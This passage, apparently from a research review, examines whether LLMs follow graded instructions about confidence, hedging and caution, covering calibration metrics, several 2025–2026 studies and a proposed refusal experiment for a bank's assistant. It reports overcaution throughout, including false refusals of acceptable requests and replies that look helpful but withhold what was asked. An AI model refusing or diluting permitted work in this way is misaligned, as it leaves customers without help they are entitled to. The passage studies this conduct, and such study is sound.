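An obvious way to keep the other quality from changing is to name it too, as in "somewhat more cautious, but just as helpful". Cho and colleagues tried this with plain adjectives and got mixed results. A judge found Llama 3 8B's "concise" replies more concise than neutral ones 81 per cent of the time, but more expert only 28 per cent of the time. Asking for "concise and expert" raised the figure for expertise to 71 per cent but lowered the figure for conciseness to 48 per cent, about chance. But with Qwen3 8B, "polite and efficient" produced replies that seemed both more polite and more efficient than those for "polite" alone.

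The bank would do better to compare old and new replies side by side than to score the new ones separately. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that a judge scoring one reply at a time saw a drop in quality of only 3.5 per cent, but the same judge saw a drop of 23 per cent when comparing pairs. If the comparison shows that caution is removing useful detail, the bank could have the assistant draft a full answer first and then revise it for caution. In that study, drafting first and revising afterwards recovered most of the content when the rule was about commas, but the researchers did not try it with caution.

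## Whether stated confidence and hedging follow the instructed level

Unlike formality or redness, confidence has a right level. If the bank's assistant answers questions about overdraft fees correctly nine times in ten, it should be about 90 per cent confident in those answers, whatever its standing instructions say. An instruction such as "be much less confident" can therefore conflict with accuracy.

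A model can express confidence as a number, such as "85 per cent sure", or by hedging with words such as "probably" or "I think". The main experiment on instructed levels of confidence used numbers, which are easier to score.

### How to score stated confidence

Researchers usually score confidence calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. With $n_b$ of the $N$ answers in bin $b$,

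$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\rvert.$$

A second score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence assigned at random would score 50 per cent on average.

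Suppose an assistant answers ten questions. It states 90 per cent confidence in five answers, of which four are right, and 60 per cent in the other five, of which two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 points, so the ECE is 15 points. Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 17/24, or 71 per cent.

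If the assistant lowers every figure by 15 points, to 75 and 45, the ECE falls to 5. The AUROC stays at 71 per cent because the answers keep the same ranking by confidence. If the assistant states 60 per cent for all ten answers, the ECE falls to zero, which is perfect calibration, but the AUROC falls to 50 per cent, so its stated confidence is useless for finding the wrong answers.

### Five levels of confidence

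In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100 under five prompts, labelled "very cautious", "cautious", "vanilla" (no steering), "confident" and "very confident". The seven benchmarks covered school mathematics, dates, counting objects, multi-step reasoning about general knowledge (StrategyQA), sport, law and business ethics. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, all now old.

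The paper reports average confidence at each level only for GPT-3.5 answering without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows by how many points each prompt raised or lowered confidence from the unsteered average.

| Benchmark | "Very cautious" | "Cautious" | "Confident" | "Very confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | −25.98 | −1.02 | −1.58 | +5.36 |
| Dates | −25.33 | −1.22 | −1.44 | −0.69 |
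| Business ethics | −20.49 | −0.04 | −1.79 | +2.05 |
| Law | −17.74 | −1.59 | −1.33 | +3.26 |
| StrategyQA | −16.94 | −0.99 | −1.02 | +1.41 |
| Counting objects | −16.93 | −0.13 | −0.09 | +0.08 |
| Sport | −14.66 | −0.83 | −0.47 | +1.71 |

Three of the four steps up the five-level scale raised average confidence on all seven benchmarks, but the step from the unsteered prompt to "confident" lowered it on all seven. The response is therefore not monotonic on any benchmark. Zhou, Jin and colleagues mention the fall on business ethics as an example of a moderate level moving confidence in the wrong direction, but the other six benchmarks show the same fall. On four benchmarks, the "confident" prompt produced lower confidence than the "cautious" one. The falls are small, though falls on all seven would happen by chance only about once in 128 tries. Despite these falls, the Spearman correlation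 between level and response averages 0.76, which seems fairly high.

The sizes of the changes were also very uneven. "Very cautious" lowered confidence by an average of 19.7 points and "cautious" by 0.8, a ratio of about 24, whereas Cliff's multiplier for "very" is 1.25. "Very confident" raised confidence by only 1.9 points. That increase was probably small partly because of a ceiling effect, since GPT-3.5 was already stating 100 per cent confidence on counting questions that it got right about half the time. But a ceiling can't explain why the "confident" prompt lowered average confidence.

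Zhou, Jin and colleagues show histograms for Llama 3 on five of the benchmarks and describe the distributions as changing gradually from level to level. Without the averages, a reader can't check the change at each step.

### What the prompts actually said

The full prompts differed by much more than the adjective and adverb in their labels. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) also reproduce these prompts in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*. The "cautious" prompt told the model that it was making important decisions and should avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence, but never told it to be cautious. The "very cautious" prompt added an instruction to be cautious and an order to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers".

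That last clause could account for the whole 20-point drop. A model that ignored "very cautious" and followed only the instruction about its numbers would produce much the same results. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of "very", so the ratio of 24 is not evidence against Cliff.

The "confident" prompt also opened with the line about important decisions, then told the model to avoid giving a right answer with low confidence. A perfectly informed model would satisfy this prompt and the "cautious" one with identical numbers, high for its right answers and low for its wrong ones. Both prompts are requests for accuracy, so there was little reason to expect higher confidence under the "confident" prompt than under the "cautious" one. The mention of important decisions may also have slightly lowered GPT-3.5's stated confidence in both cases.

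Shifts of a point or two are hard to interpret because stated confidence also responds to wording that has nothing to do with degree. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open models with different remarks before the question. Some remarks praised the model, some insulted its grasp of logic and grammar, and one was about discussing philosophy with a toaster. All three kinds raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the probability the model internally assigned to its answer. Instructing the models to report those internal probabilities did not significantly improve the match.

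Rewording the request for confidence also matters. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, a January 2026 comparison of ways to estimate confidence, a measure of stability was 0.986 when the request stayed fixed and 0.913 when the researchers varied its scale or key term. Newer models may be steadier, as *Look It Up* (2025) reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the confidence that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet stated under two equivalent wordings. These correlations suggest that both wordings rank answers in a fairly similar order, but they would not show whether one wording raised every figure by ten points.

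### Combining the levels

Zhou, Jin and colleagues did not set out to measure degree words. They wanted better confidence scores, and their method puts each question to the model at all five levels and combines the results. Let $\mu$ be the average of the five stated confidences and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The consistency of the confidences is

$$\kappa_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu},$$

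which is 1 if all five are equal and falls as they spread out. The consistency of the answers, $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$, is the share of the five replies that give the most common answer. The final confidence is

$$c = \mu\,\kappa_{\text{ans}}\,\kappa_{\text{conf}}.$$

Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident in its answers to two questions without steering. On the first, it gives the same answer at all five levels, with confidence of 80, 85, 90, 90 and 95 per cent. The average is 88, the standard deviation is about 5, and the final confidence is 83 per cent. On the second, the "very cautious" prompt lowers its confidence to 20 per cent and changes its answer, while the other four levels produce the same figures as before. The average is 76, the standard deviation is about 28, and the final confidence is 44 per cent.

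The method assumes that confidence which holds steady under pressure is a sign of a well-supported answer, so it works only if the response to an instruction differs from question to question. An assistant that obeyed perfectly, and stated 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent on every question, would get the same $\kappa_{\text{conf}}$ every time. An operator might want degree words to be followed this consistently, but the method would then be useless for telling which answers to trust.

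On the counting questions, GPT-3.5 lowered its confidence in some answers more than in others. Under the "very cautious" prompt alone, about 90 per cent of the answers that kept 100 per cent confidence were right, compared with about 10 per cent of those that fell to 10 per cent confidence. The AUROC rose by 29 points, which a uniform cut in confidence could not have caused.

The full method improved both scores for all three models. The table gives averages over the seven benchmarks, in per cent, when the models reasoned step by step.

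| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, combined | AUROC, unsteered | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29.8 | 12.6 | 56.2 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.1 | 7.3 | 58.1 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4 | 10.7 | 7.2 | 65.5 | 81.1 |

The Llama 3 figures need some caution because another table in the paper lists a combined ECE of 7.9, and its values for individual benchmarks differ by much more (20.9 instead of 3.3 for law).

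Some of the improvement comes from asking five times, regardless of how the prompts are worded. On five of the benchmarks, giving GPT-3.5 the same prompt repeatedly and checking whether its answers agreed raised its AUROC from 56.4 to 73.0, while using the five levels raised it to 75.4. The levels made a bigger difference for Llama 3, which scored 65.2 with repetition and 74.5 with the levels. They also produced a clearly lower ECE for both models.

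The method reduces accuracy because it uses the final confidence to choose among the five answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 64.9 to 61.4 per cent. Choosing the most common answer instead raised accuracy to 66.8 per cent and kept the ECE almost as low, at 12.9, so a majority vote looks better for most purposes.

### When obeying makes confidence less accurate

A general instruction to be less confident can improve an overconfident assistant's calibration, but it risks making a well-calibrated assistant underconfident. If an assistant states 90 per cent confidence on 100 answers and gets 65 right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 25 points. Suppose "be much less confident" lowers every figure by 20 points, roughly the effect of the "very cautious" prompt on GPT-3.5. The assistant then states 70 per cent, and its ECE falls to 5 points. For a second assistant that also states 90 per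 cent but gets 90 answers right, the same instruction raises the ECE from zero to 20 points.

An instruction to sound less confident helps only if it lowers the model's stated confidence by less than twice the model's overconfidence. A larger reduction would leave the model more underconfident than it was overconfident. The operator can measure the overconfidence only by comparing the model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Overconfidence may also differ by subject, in which case no single wording will suit both overdraft fees and inheritance tax.

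GPT-4's results loosely fit this account. With step-by-step reasoning, the combined levels cut its ECE from 23.0 to 9.9 points on law and from 18.5 to 11.5 on StrategyQA, both of which had been badly calibrated. Its error rose from 6.6 to 8.4 on dates and from 6.1 to 9.3 on business ethics. But its error fell on mathematics and counting, where it had started just as low, probably because the method lowers confidence more on some questions than on others. The ethics benchmark has only about 100 questions, so the three-point rise there could be chance. Llama 3's error without reasoning rose more on the same benchmark, from 15.0 to 26.5.

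The formula makes such setbacks more likely. Neither consistency score can exceed 1, so the final confidence is never higher than the average of the five, which the "very cautious" prompt has usually lowered already. This suits the overconfident models that Zhou, Jin and colleagues tested, but it would worsen the calibration of an underconfident model.

Miao, Cho and Ungar retested SteerConf against their own method on three models with about 7 billion parameters. On general knowledge, SteerConf lowered Mistral 7B's ECE from 18.5 with ordinary prompting to 15.5. On reading comprehension, where the errors were already low, it raised Mistral's from 3.2 to 4.7 and DeepSeek 7B's from 4.4 to 10.7. The comparison is rough because the ordinary figures come from the models' internal probabilities, not their stated confidence. SteerConf looks far worse on four other benchmarks, but those figures are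 best ignored. On two of them, its error is 2.18 times the ordinary error for all three models, which would be unlikely if each had been measured separately.

The conflict affects the bank if its assistant passes queries to staff whenever its stated confidence is below 75 per cent. If the assistant is well calibrated at 90 per cent and an instruction lowers its stated confidence to 70, every query goes to staff, even though the answers are as good as before.

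### Hedging in ordinary replies

Most customers will see phrases like "I think the fee is £12" rather than percentages. The bank will want to know whether telling the model to "hedge less" or "be much less certain" changes how many hedges appear and how strong they are, and whether they still appear in the doubtful answers.

Confidence stated in words was less informative than confidence stated as a number, at least for one small model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times and weighted the votes by its stated confidence. Accuracy was 73.1 per cent with unweighted votes, 75.3 per cent when the model described itself as "very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain", and 78.3 per cent when it gave a score from 0 to 10.

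Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether 16 models hedge when they have reason to. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a claim by sampling 20 more replies and checking how many agreed with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored how decisively the model had worded the claim, from 0 to 1. Its scores agreed moderately well with people's, with correlations of about 0.67. For a reply with $N$ claims, the faithfulness score is

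$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lvert \text{decisiveness}_n - \text{confidence}_n\rvert.$$

They averaged $F$ over ten bands of confidence, so that a model could not score well merely by being sure of most things.

With no instruction about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and many stated nearly everything as fact. Four different instructions to express uncertainty raised the averages by similar amounts. With the best of these prompts for each dataset, the averages reached only 0.50 to 0.62. Across datasets, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models. The instructions evidently made the models hedge more but did little to make them hedge where they were less confident.

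Longer prompts that told the model it was good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging phrases worked better. On one set of factual questions, they raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75, while the examples alone raised it to about 0.69. People preferred the new replies in 83 per cent of comparisons.

The scores are less impressive than they look, because a model can raise its score by hedging every claim equally. If internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that is always fully decisive is off by 0.5 on average and scores 0.5, while one that hedges every claim to the same moderate degree is off by 0.25 on average and scores 0.75. GPT-4o mini could therefore have reached its best score without distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones.

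A later study gives some reason to suspect that this is part of what happens. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, told 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences containing it. Even if a model used "perhaps" for things it was nearly sure of, a reader could learn what the word meant if the model used it consistently.

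The averages for each phrase were only partly stable. GPT-5's were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same task and by 0.26 on other tasks. The averages within a task were also close together, with a standard deviation of between 8 and 29 per cent of the mean, depending on the model. For most models, the order of the phrases seemed similar from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Leaving out the unhedged sentences cut the rank correlation from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Liu and Cohan tried a *MetaFaith*-style prompt on four models, the averages became even closer together in all four.

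These results raise a problem for setting hedging by degrees. If a model uses "probably" and "possibly" at almost the same level of internal confidence, instructing it to hedge more strongly may change its wording without giving the reader any new information about how confident it is.

None of these instructions specified a degree, however. No published experiment seems to have compared "slightly less certain" with "much less certain" in otherwise identical prompts and measured the number of hedges, their strength and how well they track accuracy. All three measurements are necessary. A count alone, for example, would not show whether the hedged answers were the wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and, when told to hedge much more, goes from 10 hedged answers to 50. Those 50 could include all 20 errors, or only about 10 if the hedges fell at random.

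The placement of hedges matters because people react to them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges placed on exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59 to 34 per cent, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the system placed the hedges using its own estimate of uncertainty, acceptance fell by 16 points on the errors it flagged and by 18 points on correct turns. Neither fall was statistically significant, but the pattern is consistent with badly placed hedges reducing trust in correct answers as much as in wrong ones.

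An instruction to hedge more may also lose some of its effect on readers if the caveats make replies longer. According to UC Irvine (2025), an experiment by Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that readers' confidence rose as the wording went from low to medium to high confidence. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

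Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing hedges to match an estimate of confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes training on replies in which each band of confidence has its own phrase, starting with "impossible" for 0 to 10 per cent. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead has a model rewrite a finished reply to match hedging words whose strength was rated in advance, though by other language models and not by readers.

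An operator who wants more or less hedging could use this idea to set how likely an error must be before the assistant mentions doubt. The bank might set the threshold at 5 per cent for mortgages and 20 per cent for branch opening hours. The assistant would then hedge more on mortgages without claiming to be less sure than it is.

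## Whether refusal and risk-taking follow instructed levels of caution

Refusal is mostly all-or-nothing within a single reply, unlike hedging, which can increase gradually. If a customer asks a bank's assistant to send £900 to a new payee, the assistant either helps or declines. The size of the effect of "be somewhat more cautious" can therefore be seen only over many requests, as a change in the share the assistant refuses. That change depends on the requests as well as on the instruction.

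### Why one instruction can look both weak and strong

Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant refuses a particular request. A simple model of an instruction to be more cautious is that it adds the same amount, $\delta$, to the log-odds of refusal for every request:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \delta.$$

This would happen if, for instance, the assistant refused whenever its rough estimate of the risk passed a limit, and the instruction lowered that limit. A shift of one unit multiplies the odds of refusal by about 2.7. It raises a refusal rate of 2 per cent to about 5 per cent, 50 per cent to about 73, and 95 per cent to about 98. The same instruction would therefore seem weak if tested on everyday requests and strong if tested on borderline ones.

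Averages over a mixed set of requests can mislead even more. Suppose the assistant refuses half of the requests in a test 2 per cent of the time and the other half 98 per cent of the time. Its average refusal rate is 50 per cent, and an instruction that produces a shift of one unit raises it only to about 52. If the assistant had refused every request 50 per cent of the time, the same instruction would have raised the average to 73.

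According to *RAW* (2026), most safety-tuned models refuse steadily more often as requests become riskier. For the riskiest tenth of requests, the refusal rate was 11 per cent for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 42 per cent for a GPT-4 Turbo version from later that year, and 26 per cent for one from January 2024. An instruction that raised the log-odds of refusal by one would add about 14 percentage points to the 11 per cent rate and 24 to the 42 per cent rate. An instruction could therefore seem stronger after an update even though its effect in log-odds was the same.

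Some replies are neither a clear yes nor a clear no. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 refused risky requests outright much more often than other models did, while Claude models tended to decline more softly and give some explanation. An assistant told to be somewhat more cautious could leave out more details without openly refusing. Whether that counts as a refusal depends on the labelling rules. Under the rules in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a reply is a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for.

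### Cautious and aggressive investors

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tested prompts for both more and less caution, though they measured choices, not refusals. They gave six small open models a 13-question test of risk tolerance from personal finance. One question offers a choice of $1,000 in cash (1 point), a 50 per cent chance of $5,000 (2 points), a 25 per cent chance of $10,000 (3 points) or a 5 per cent chance of $100,000 (4 points). The models answered under neutral, cautious and aggressive prompts, with five wordings of each. The table shows their average total scores; higher scores mean more appetite for risk.

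| Model | Cautious | Neutral | Aggressive | Shift towards caution | Shift towards risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 | 11.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 | 6.8 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 25.0 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
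| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 21.5 | 24.9 | 31.4 | 3.4 | 6.5 |

All six models moved in the instructed direction, but none moved equally far towards risk and towards caution. Five moved further towards risk, and the tuned Qwen model moved more than three times as far that way. The base Llama model moved further towards caution.

Some of this asymmetry comes from the scale. Each question scores at least 1 point, so the lowest possible total is 13, and the neutral scores are already fairly close to it. The tuned Qwen model's score could fall by 9.7 points from neutral, and it fell by 70 per cent of that. It could rise by at most 29.3 points, and it rose by at least 75 per cent of that. The two shifts are much closer in size as shares of the available range than they are in points.

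The cautious and risk-seeking prompts also weren't matched for strength. They described people, such as a retiree on a fixed income who can't afford any losses, or a trader from an online forum who is unfazed by losing everything, and nobody had checked that these characters were equally far from neutral. The experiment had only one level on each side, so it can't show whether "slightly cautious" would have produced behaviour between neutral and cautious. Wang and colleagues describe the effect of prompting as qualitative, not quantitative.

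To set an exact degree of caution, they turned to a standard formula from economics. It gives a sum of money $x$ the value

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma},$$

or $\ln x$ when $\gamma = 1$. The larger $\gamma$ is, the more the investor dislikes risk. Wang and colleagues describe 0.71 as slight risk aversion and 1 as moderate, and they use −5 for an investor who seeks risk. Take an even chance of $100 or $200, which is worth $150 on average. The moderately cautious investor values it as much as a certain $\sqrt{100 \times 200}$, or about $141. For the slightly cautious investor the figure is about $144, and for the risk-seeker about $179. Here "slightly" and "moderately" have precise meanings, and the two are only about $3 apart.

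Showing the models up to 40 of the target investor's choices did not help them to choose as that investor would. Training them on pairs of preferred and rejected choices worked better. On new gambles, the trained models matched 85 to 94 per cent of the choices of the slightly and moderately cautious investors. This is weaker evidence of fine control than it seems, because two investors this similar would probably make the same choice most of the time, and a model trained to imitate one might score nearly as well on the other.

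Training on gambles also changed the models' answers to a second questionnaire, shifting their attitudes to financial risk more than their attitudes to ethical, social, recreational or health risks. An assistant that has become more careful with money may therefore be no more careful about what it tells a customer. Zhu and colleagues saw a similarly uneven effect when they steered models' choices between gambles.

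### Pressing a model to answer

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) counted false refusals, meaning refusals of acceptable requests, in 16 open models while varying how strictly the prompt demanded an answer. The models had to do harmless tasks that involved classifying texts from the viewpoint of a given kind of person, for example by saying whether a Muslim or a white person would find a text offensive. The loosest prompts only asked the question. The next level added "Only answer with the label", and the strictest also told the model it had to pick one of the options.

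Several models refused far less often when the prompts were stricter. On the offensiveness task, Llama 3 8B refused 54.6 per cent of the loosest prompts, Qwen1.5 32B 52.0 per cent and Gemma 2 9B 39.7 per cent. Their average refusal rates over all three levels were 23.5, 17.3 and 13.2 per cent. Each level made up about a third of the prompts, so Llama must have refused about 8 per cent of the stricter prompts, and the other two models well under 1 per cent.

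The two Llama 2 models apparently did the opposite, refusing more often when the prompts were stricter. They refused 60.9 and 74.3 per cent of the loosest prompts but averaged 76.5 and 87.4 per cent overall, which implies rates of about 84 and 94 per cent on the stricter ones. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues list both models as examples of the general trend, but the averages they report contradict this. An older study of survey questions, *My Answer is C* (2024), also found that stricter instructions generally reduced refusals and that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was an exception. So an operator can't know without testing a model whether stricter instructions will raise or lower its refusal rate.

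The third level of strictness had the same average effect as the second. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues estimated how much each prompt changed the log-odds of refusal compared with one of the loosest prompts. The change averaged −0.70 for the loosest level and −1.80 for each of the two stricter levels. Rewording also mattered more than strictness, since the three loosest prompts differed from one another by up to 1.64, while the average for the loosest level differed from the others by 1.10.

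That last result may partly reflect how the researchers counted refusals, since some of the false refusals may have been answers. Their program counted any reply that began with a phrase on a list, which included "No," as well as phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Two of the three loosest prompts asked whether a given person would classify the text as offensive or not, and a reply starting with "No," could be a valid answer to that question. The third was worded in a way that doesn't invite a "no", and it produced by far the fewest refusals of the three.

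Even without that problem, the experiment differs from a test of degree words because it used instructions to comply rather than to be cautious, and each level added a new demand instead of strengthening the same one.

### When a sudden jump is correct

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) kept the instruction fixed and varied the requests. They started with questions that models could answer from a supplied text, then introduced flaws of low, medium or high severity, such as two conflicting figures for a company's revenue. A good model should answer despite a low-severity flaw but refuse when the severity is medium or high.

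Refusal rates rose by an average of 47 percentage points between low and medium severity. The researchers wanted this jump, because the correct response changes from answering to refusing at that point. It is therefore not evidence of how models respond to graded instructions, although a similar jump between "slightly" and "somewhat" would look badly out of proportion.

The results provide a good test of the log-odds account. When the models had a single text to work from, GPT-4o refused 62.8 per cent of the answerable questions and 95.7 per cent of the unanswerable ones, while o4-mini refused 17.8 and 78.5 per cent. In log-odds, the gap between the two refusal rates is 2.6 for GPT-4o and 2.8 for o4-mini, so the models seem to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well, with GPT-4o more inclined to refuse both. In percentage points, the gaps are 33 and 61, which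 would make o4-mini look almost twice as good at telling them apart.

Among the models Muhamed and colleagues compared, those that wrongly refused fewer requests also tended to miss more of the requests they should have refused (a correlation of −0.78). If telling a model to "be more cautious" only makes it more likely to refuse both kinds of request, the bank will face the same trade-off. Suppose the assistant refuses 90 per cent of the requests it should refuse and 5 per cent of those it should accept. The table shows what happens as instructions shift the log-odds of refusal for both kinds of request by one unit at a time.

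| Shift in log-odds | Justified refusals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 96.1% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 51.4% |

The first unit adds about 6 percentage points to justified refusals and 7.5 to false ones, whereas the third adds less than 1 point to justified refusals and more than 23 to false ones. False refusals outnumber justified ones by even more when most requests are legitimate. If 100 in every 10,000 requests deserve a refusal, the first unit stops about 6 more of them and turns away about 740 more customers with acceptable requests.

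In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found curves of roughly this kind when they used activation steering to make three small models refuse more. Justified and false refusals both rose as the steering got stronger, until the models refused nearly everything. In the Gemma model, justified refusals approached their limit first, so increasing the steering further mostly added false ones.

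Joad and colleagues built their steering vectors from eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete requests and of requests beyond the model's abilities. The choice of vector affected how a model refused much more than how often. One vector made it talk about safety, and another made it say that it didn't understand. A bank that used this method to get a particular kind of caution would therefore probably still face the trade-off. Prompts may be more selective, because a model can apply the reason that a prompt gives.

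### When the instruction gives a reason

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions that gave different reasons to refuse. Three models were given 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. One instruction told the model to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence or the answer was uncertain. Another told it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally, and a third told it to refuse anything that "should not be answered".

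The first instruction raised the overall refusal rate of InternVL3-8B, a small open model, from 26.6 to 65.4 per cent when it came before the question. The published rates for each question type show whether the log-odds of refusal shifted equally across types.

| Type of question | No instruction | With instruction | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or philosophical | 2.6% | 51.8% | 49.2 | 3.7 |
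| Vague description | 7.0% | 42.2% | 35.2 | 2.3 |
| Depends on missing context | 45.0% | 83.8% | 38.8 | 1.8 |
| False premise | 62.8% | 88.8% | 26.0 | 1.5 |

The shift clearly wasn't equal across question types. A shift of 1.5 units would have raised the rate for subjective questions only to about 11 per cent. The instruction may have affected these questions most because it mentioned uncertainty, which describes philosophical questions well. Averaging could also account for part of the difference. If the model already refused some false-premise questions every time and was certain to answer others, the average for that group would move less than the average for a group of borderline questions. Assuming an equal shift is a useful starting point for predicting refusals, but an instruction's meaning can make its effect much stronger for some requests than for others.

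Of the three instructions, the one about harm is closest to "be more cautious". When it came after the question, InternVL3-8B's overall refusal rate barely changed, from 26.6 to 26.8 per cent, but its refusal rates for two types of question moved substantially in opposite directions. Refusals of false-premise questions rose from 62.8 to 73.4 per cent, while refusals of questions with missing context fell from 45.0 to 35.6 per cent.

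Even the instruction's position had a large effect. Moving the instruction about evidence from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points in both InternVL models and raised them by 15 points in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Across all three models and instructions, the move changed 14 to 24 per cent of individual replies from answering to refusing or the reverse. Any effect of changing "slightly" to "somewhat" would have to be distinguishable from changes of that size.

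Suresh and colleagues also checked for false refusals by asking specially trained versions of the models to describe each of 176 images, and none refused. This is reassuring about plain requests, but a model that refuses one such request in a thousand could become several times more cautious and still pass the test. Testing borderline requests that the model should accept would be much more informative.

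### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have changed only the adverb in an instruction about caution and counted refusals. The studies above changed the character the model was playing, the demand for an answer, the quality of the material or the reason for refusing. They therefore cannot show whether "much more cautious" produces more refusals than "somewhat more cautious", or how many more.

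The experiment would be fairly easy to design. It needs a graded set of instructions that differ only in the modifier, such as "be slightly more cautious", "be somewhat more cautious" and "be much more cautious". It also needs two controls: a prompt with no instruction, to measure the starting rate, and a plain "be more cautious", to show whether the modifiers add anything. Each version should run in a fresh session.

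The requests should cover the whole range of risk. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) is a good example, with 300 requests at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. A third are borderline, where a change in caution is easiest to see. Each request has two paraphrases. A test of degree words would also need to paraphrase the instruction and place it in different parts of the prompt, to check that changing the adverb affects behaviour more than rewording or moving the instruction does.

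The results could then go into a model such as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a_i + b_w + c_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the assistant's tendency to refuse request $i$, $b_w$ is the effect of the modifier $w$ and $c_j$ is the effect of the wording $j$. The bank's four requirements become questions about $b_w$. It should be above zero, it should never fall as the words get stronger, its sizes should match a standard chosen in advance, and it should be about the same for every kind of request and every wording.

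Cliff's multipliers could supply one such standard. If "more cautious" raises the log-odds of refusal by 1, the expected rise is 0.54 for "slightly" and 0.66 for "somewhat". For a request that the assistant refuses half the time, those rises give refusal rates of 63.2 and 65.9 per cent. A researcher would need about 4,800 independent replies for each word to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For requests with a starting refusal rate of 2 per cent, the number is over 30,000. Using the same requests for every word would reduce these numbers, but repeated replies to one request are correlated, so they add less information than replies to new requests. A small study that found no difference between "slightly" and "somewhat" would therefore be only weak evidence that the two words have the same effect.

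The researchers should record partial answers, extra warnings and requests for confirmation as well as refusals, since strong wording may lead the assistant to ask a question instead of acting, as it did near the limit of Tabach's budgets. People who don't know which instruction the assistant received should judge whether each refusal was justified.

Finally, people should take the same test. Bank staff could read the requests under the same instructions and decide which to refuse. Some should see only one instruction, as the assistant does, and others the whole ladder of instructions, because intensifiers often have little effect on people who have nothing to compare them with. If staff who see only "somewhat more cautious" refuse no more requests than those who see only "slightly more cautious", the bank has little reason to expect a difference from its assistant.
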